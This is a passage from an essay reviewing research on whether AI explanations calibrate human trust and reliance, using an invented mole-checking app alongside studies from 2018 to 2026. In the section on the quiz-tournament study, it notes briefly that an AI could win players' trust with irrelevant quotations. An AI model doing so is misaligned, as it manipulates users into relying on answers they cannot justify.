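Persuasive explanations raise joint accuracy because the users are so bad at the task themselves. Users given these explanations accept 12 more right labels and 6 more wrong ones than the group without explanations. By accepting those 18 labels they get 12 right, whereas they would have got 9 right by setting them aside. They would do better still by accepting every label, which would give 80 per cent accuracy, the same as the app alone. Only the users with checkable explanations exceed that.

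The ranking also depends on the users' own skill. If they were right on 80 per cent of the labels they rejected, joint accuracy would be about 83 per cent without explanations and 81 per cent with persuasive ones. The two accuracies would be equal if users were right on two-thirds of the labels they rejected. The same explanation could therefore help hikers and harm dermatologists without changing how often either group accepted the app's labels.

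Joint accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose 10 of the app's 20 wrong labels call a melanoma harmless, and users accept these as often as the other wrong labels. Users with persuasive explanations would then accept 9 of the 10, compared with 6 for users without explanations and 3 for users with checkable explanations. A hospital might reasonably reject the persuasive explanations even though they raise joint accuracy.

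### Experiments up to 2021

Early evidence in favour of explanations often matched the pattern in the persuasive column of the table. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that in every one the AI alone would have done better than people using it. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI 75 per cent and the AI alone 87 per cent. When an AI is so much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the explanations in this study made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong.

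Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, meaning its estimated probability of being right. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions.

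On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. They often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how this happened. When the AI highlighted only words that supported its answer, a reader could stop at a positive first sentence and miss the complaint at the end. Readers over-relied on the AI less when it highlighted words for both answers. Bansal and colleagues then had the AI explain only its own answer when it was confident and both answers when it was not, but this did not significantly improve joint accuracy either.

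Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested confidence and explanations separately. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and paid them a small bonus for correct predictions. People alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent. Participants who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80 per cent, while those who did not see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. Confidence scores therefore helped people judge when to rely on the AI, but joint accuracy did not improve. The cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people, so they had no better answers to offer when its confidence was low.

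Nine more people saw bar charts of how each fact, such as age or occupation, had affected the prediction. The charts did not lead them to switch to the AI's prediction more often when it was confident, or improve their joint accuracy. With only nine people in each group compared, the experiment could detect the large effect of confidence scores but could easily have missed a smaller benefit from the charts.

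In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues varied how understandable the system itself was. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and the researchers either showed its formula or hid it. All versions predicted the same prices, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers had presented the model.

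People who saw the two-fact formula understood the model best, as measured by how well they guessed its predictions. Yet they did not follow it more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, although the model was more accurate than they were. The last two flats in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see a formula were less likely to correct these prices than people who could not.

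The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants in a note that these flats were unusual, and the difference between the formula and the black box almost disappeared. In another, participants estimated each price before seeing the model, and those with a formula corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Evidently, people can understand a model and still overlook a case where that understanding would help them.

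### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, offers a reason for these disappointing results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reached that answer is not enough.

Suppose an AI's answer to a maze is exit B. If the AI also draws the route, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much easier than solving the maze and doesn't require knowing how the AI found the route. The mole app's patch, by contrast, may accurately show that the network responded to the left border, but a hiker still cannot tell from it whether the mole is a melanoma.

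Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five maze experiments with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation saves little effort if the maze is easy to solve without help, and if the explanation is as hard to follow as the maze, people may as well accept the answer unchecked. The results supported this account. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking easy, and the amount of money at stake also affected how often people accepted wrong answers.

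This explains Bansal and colleagues' results quite well. Highlighted words save readers little effort, because they still have to read the whole review to check the AI's verdict. The same point also shows why an explanation can be understandable without being useful, like the patch on the left border.

Fok and Weld add that most decisions cannot easily be verified, whatever the explanation. For example, only a biopsy can settle whether a mole is a melanoma. But partial checks can still help. If the patch falls on a stray hair, the user still doesn't know the right label but has a good reason to take another photograph. The checkable explanations in the invented example allow only partial checks like this one, so users still accept 6 of the 20 wrong labels.

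The word "only" may be too strong if it applies to information about an AI in general. Zhang and colleagues' confidence scores did not let people verify a prediction, but people still used them to decide when to rely on the AI. An explanation that revealed the AI's uncertainty might help in the same way. Users would then know which labels to doubt, although they would need another source, such as a dermatologist, to find the right answer.

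### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people had to choose between answers. People who had an AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the AI without explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy on a task were 10 percentage points, adding explanations to the AI would raise average accuracy by less than one point.

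Even this estimate may be too high. In the 17 studies with a low risk of bias, the estimated gain was 0.05, which could be due to chance. In the four with a high risk, it was 0.28. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that show which factors mattered, those that cite similar cases and those that describe what would have changed the answer. On the other hand, some of the groups without explanations saw the AI's confidence, which made it harder for explanations to show a gain.

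Haag's results are strong evidence against expecting explanations to improve decisions by default. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because Haag analyzed only accuracy. A gain in accuracy near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that they accepted more of the system's answers, both right and wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found. Haag also did not sort explanations by whether people could use them to check the answer, so the analysis does not test Fok and Weld's thesis.

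An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with the help of a language model's responses. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and wrong responses. People relied less on wrong responses when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Both features give readers something to check, and even someone who knows nothing about the subject can notice a contradiction.

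In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems built on older language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer.

The teams' own answers were right 43 per cent of the time. A randomly chosen AI was right 59 per cent of the time, and at least one of the two AIs was right 78 per cent. The teams' final answers were right 82 per cent of the time, so they achieved complementary performance. By the researchers' count, the teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and were misled into giving up a correct answer of their own in 1.7 per cent of cases. They did much worse when one AI repeated their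 mistake, failing to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

Players abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one round, one AI agreed with the players and reported 95 per cent confidence, while the other disagreed and reported 80 per cent. The players switched to the second AI's answer, which was right, because its explanation quoted the question. They could compare the quotation with the question, which is the kind of check Fok and Weld mean.

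This is encouraging, but Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random. Easy questions may make it easier both for an AI to cite clues and for players to recognise the right answer. Explanations also had little influence overall. When teams used AI help to revise an answer, they gave an explanation as the reason in 4.4 per cent of cases and agreement between the AIs in 55 per cent. Players were drawn to explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, so an AI could win their trust with irrelevant quotations. Coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

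Studies that measure calibration through ratings are harder to interpret. All of Ventura and colleagues' participants saw the same kinds of explanation, including a map of the image regions that had influenced the AI, but the introduction varied. One group learned that slightly blurring or rotating a photograph could change the AI's assessment a lot. This group and people who had seen no examples differed in how closely their ratings of individual assessments matched the AI's performance, but only on three of the six performance measures the researchers tried. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

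Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The sets explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far people's trust ratings were from the AI's performance, but only 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves. This suggests that much of the larger figure came from differences in the AI's performance between sets, although the researchers suggest that people noticed how good the AI was in their set. The gap between ratings and performance would vary between sets even if nobody noticed. For example, someone who rated every assessment at 70 out of 100 would be 10 points too high in a set where the AI was right 60 per cent of the time, and 10 points too low in a set where it was right 80 per cent of the time.

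The results look more favourable in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 100 people pictures of how certain two models were about a collection of handwritten numbers. Both models had the same stated accuracy, but one was uncertain about far more of the numbers. Participants rated the more certain model 0.6 points higher on a six-point scale, and the researchers concluded that the pictures support trust calibration. The rating combined trustworthiness with four other qualities, including understandability, though the models' scores also differed on each of the five.

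People can evidently use such a picture to tell two models apart. But the researchers had explained that darker areas meant more certainty, so participants may simply have read the picture correctly. They never had to decide whether to accept a particular answer from a model. Someone could rank two versions of the mole app correctly and still accept every wrong label from the better one.

### Whether explanations can calibrate trust at all

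In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop trying to calibrate users' trust with post-hoc explanations. A faithful explanation of a large network, they say, is too complicated for users to understand, while a simple one misdescribes the network and gives users a false sense of understanding. As evidence, they cite findings that explanations make users rely more on both right and wrong answers. Like London, they would rather rely on careful testing, and they also want experts to certify AI systems.

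They are right that the usual explanations often fail, and Haag's analysis supports them. But some of their evidence is weaker than it seems. They cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI with explanations, but that drop is relative to using no AI. In the study, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the same AI gave no explanations. The explanations failed to protect the clinicians from the biased AI, but they did not cause the drop in accuracy.

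The dilemma also depends on the assumption that an explanation has to describe the network. A route through a maze, a quotation from the question or a link to a source can help people check an answer even if it has nothing to do with how the AI found the answer. Such explanations can be both simple and useful. Afroogh and colleagues could reply that these are evidence for the answer, not explanations of the AI. That distinction is fair, but it would limit their conclusion to explanations that describe the network.

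Certification is valuable and suits users who cannot check anything themselves. But a certified accuracy of 80 per cent would only give the users in the invented example a reason to accept every label. To reach 85 per cent, they need information about individual labels. Even with separate certificates for different kinds of mole or lighting, a user would get no warning about a hair in today's photograph.

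### What reliance leaves out

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, object to the behavioural view's use of reliance as a measure of trust, because workload, self-confidence and risk also affect reliance. In Dzindolet and colleagues' research, participants rated some aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring both trust and reliance.

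This is a good reason not to call reliance "trust", but a weaker objection to measuring reliance. If researchers assign explanations at random, busy and idle users will be spread evenly across the groups, so workload alone is unlikely to explain a difference between them. Haste also makes people accept right and wrong labels alike, so it cannot easily make them better at telling the two apart. But explanations take time to read. A user with 50 photographs to get through may tire and accept the last 20 without looking, which would make a good explanation seem useless.

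Reliance also does not show why people acted. Suppose two users each reject 14 of the app's 20 wrong labels. One noticed that the patch was on a hair, while the other rejected every dark photograph, where most of the wrong labels happened to occur. Their scores are the same until the makers fix the problem with dim light, after which the second user will reject correct labels. Researchers who want to predict behaviour under new conditions therefore also have to test users' understanding.

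Counting acceptances of wrong outputs as mistakes can also be unfair to users. Someone who is right half the time without the app, and knows only that the app is right 80 per cent of the time, should accept all its labels. A researcher who grades each decision by its outcome would record 20 mistakes in every 100 labels, although the user followed the best available policy. Fok and Weld distinguish this outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better. Outcomes are a poor test of whether a particular user was sensible, but they are still the right test of an explanation, since its purpose is to give users information they would otherwise lack.

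Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise the more general problem that calibration and appropriate reliance both require a known correct answer. They imagine a hiker who, as a storm approaches, asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly, and the hiker takes the shorter path, which has no shelter, and slips in the rain. The usual measures would count this as appropriate reliance, but the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a different question. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but object to using it when the goals and options are themselves uncertain.

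The behavioural test is therefore best suited to narrow questions with answers that can be checked. A biopsy can show whether the mole app was right to call a mole suspicious, so researchers can count how often users accepted right and wrong labels. But if the mole is a melanoma and the patient is 93 and frail, no test will show whether an AI is right to recommend surgery.
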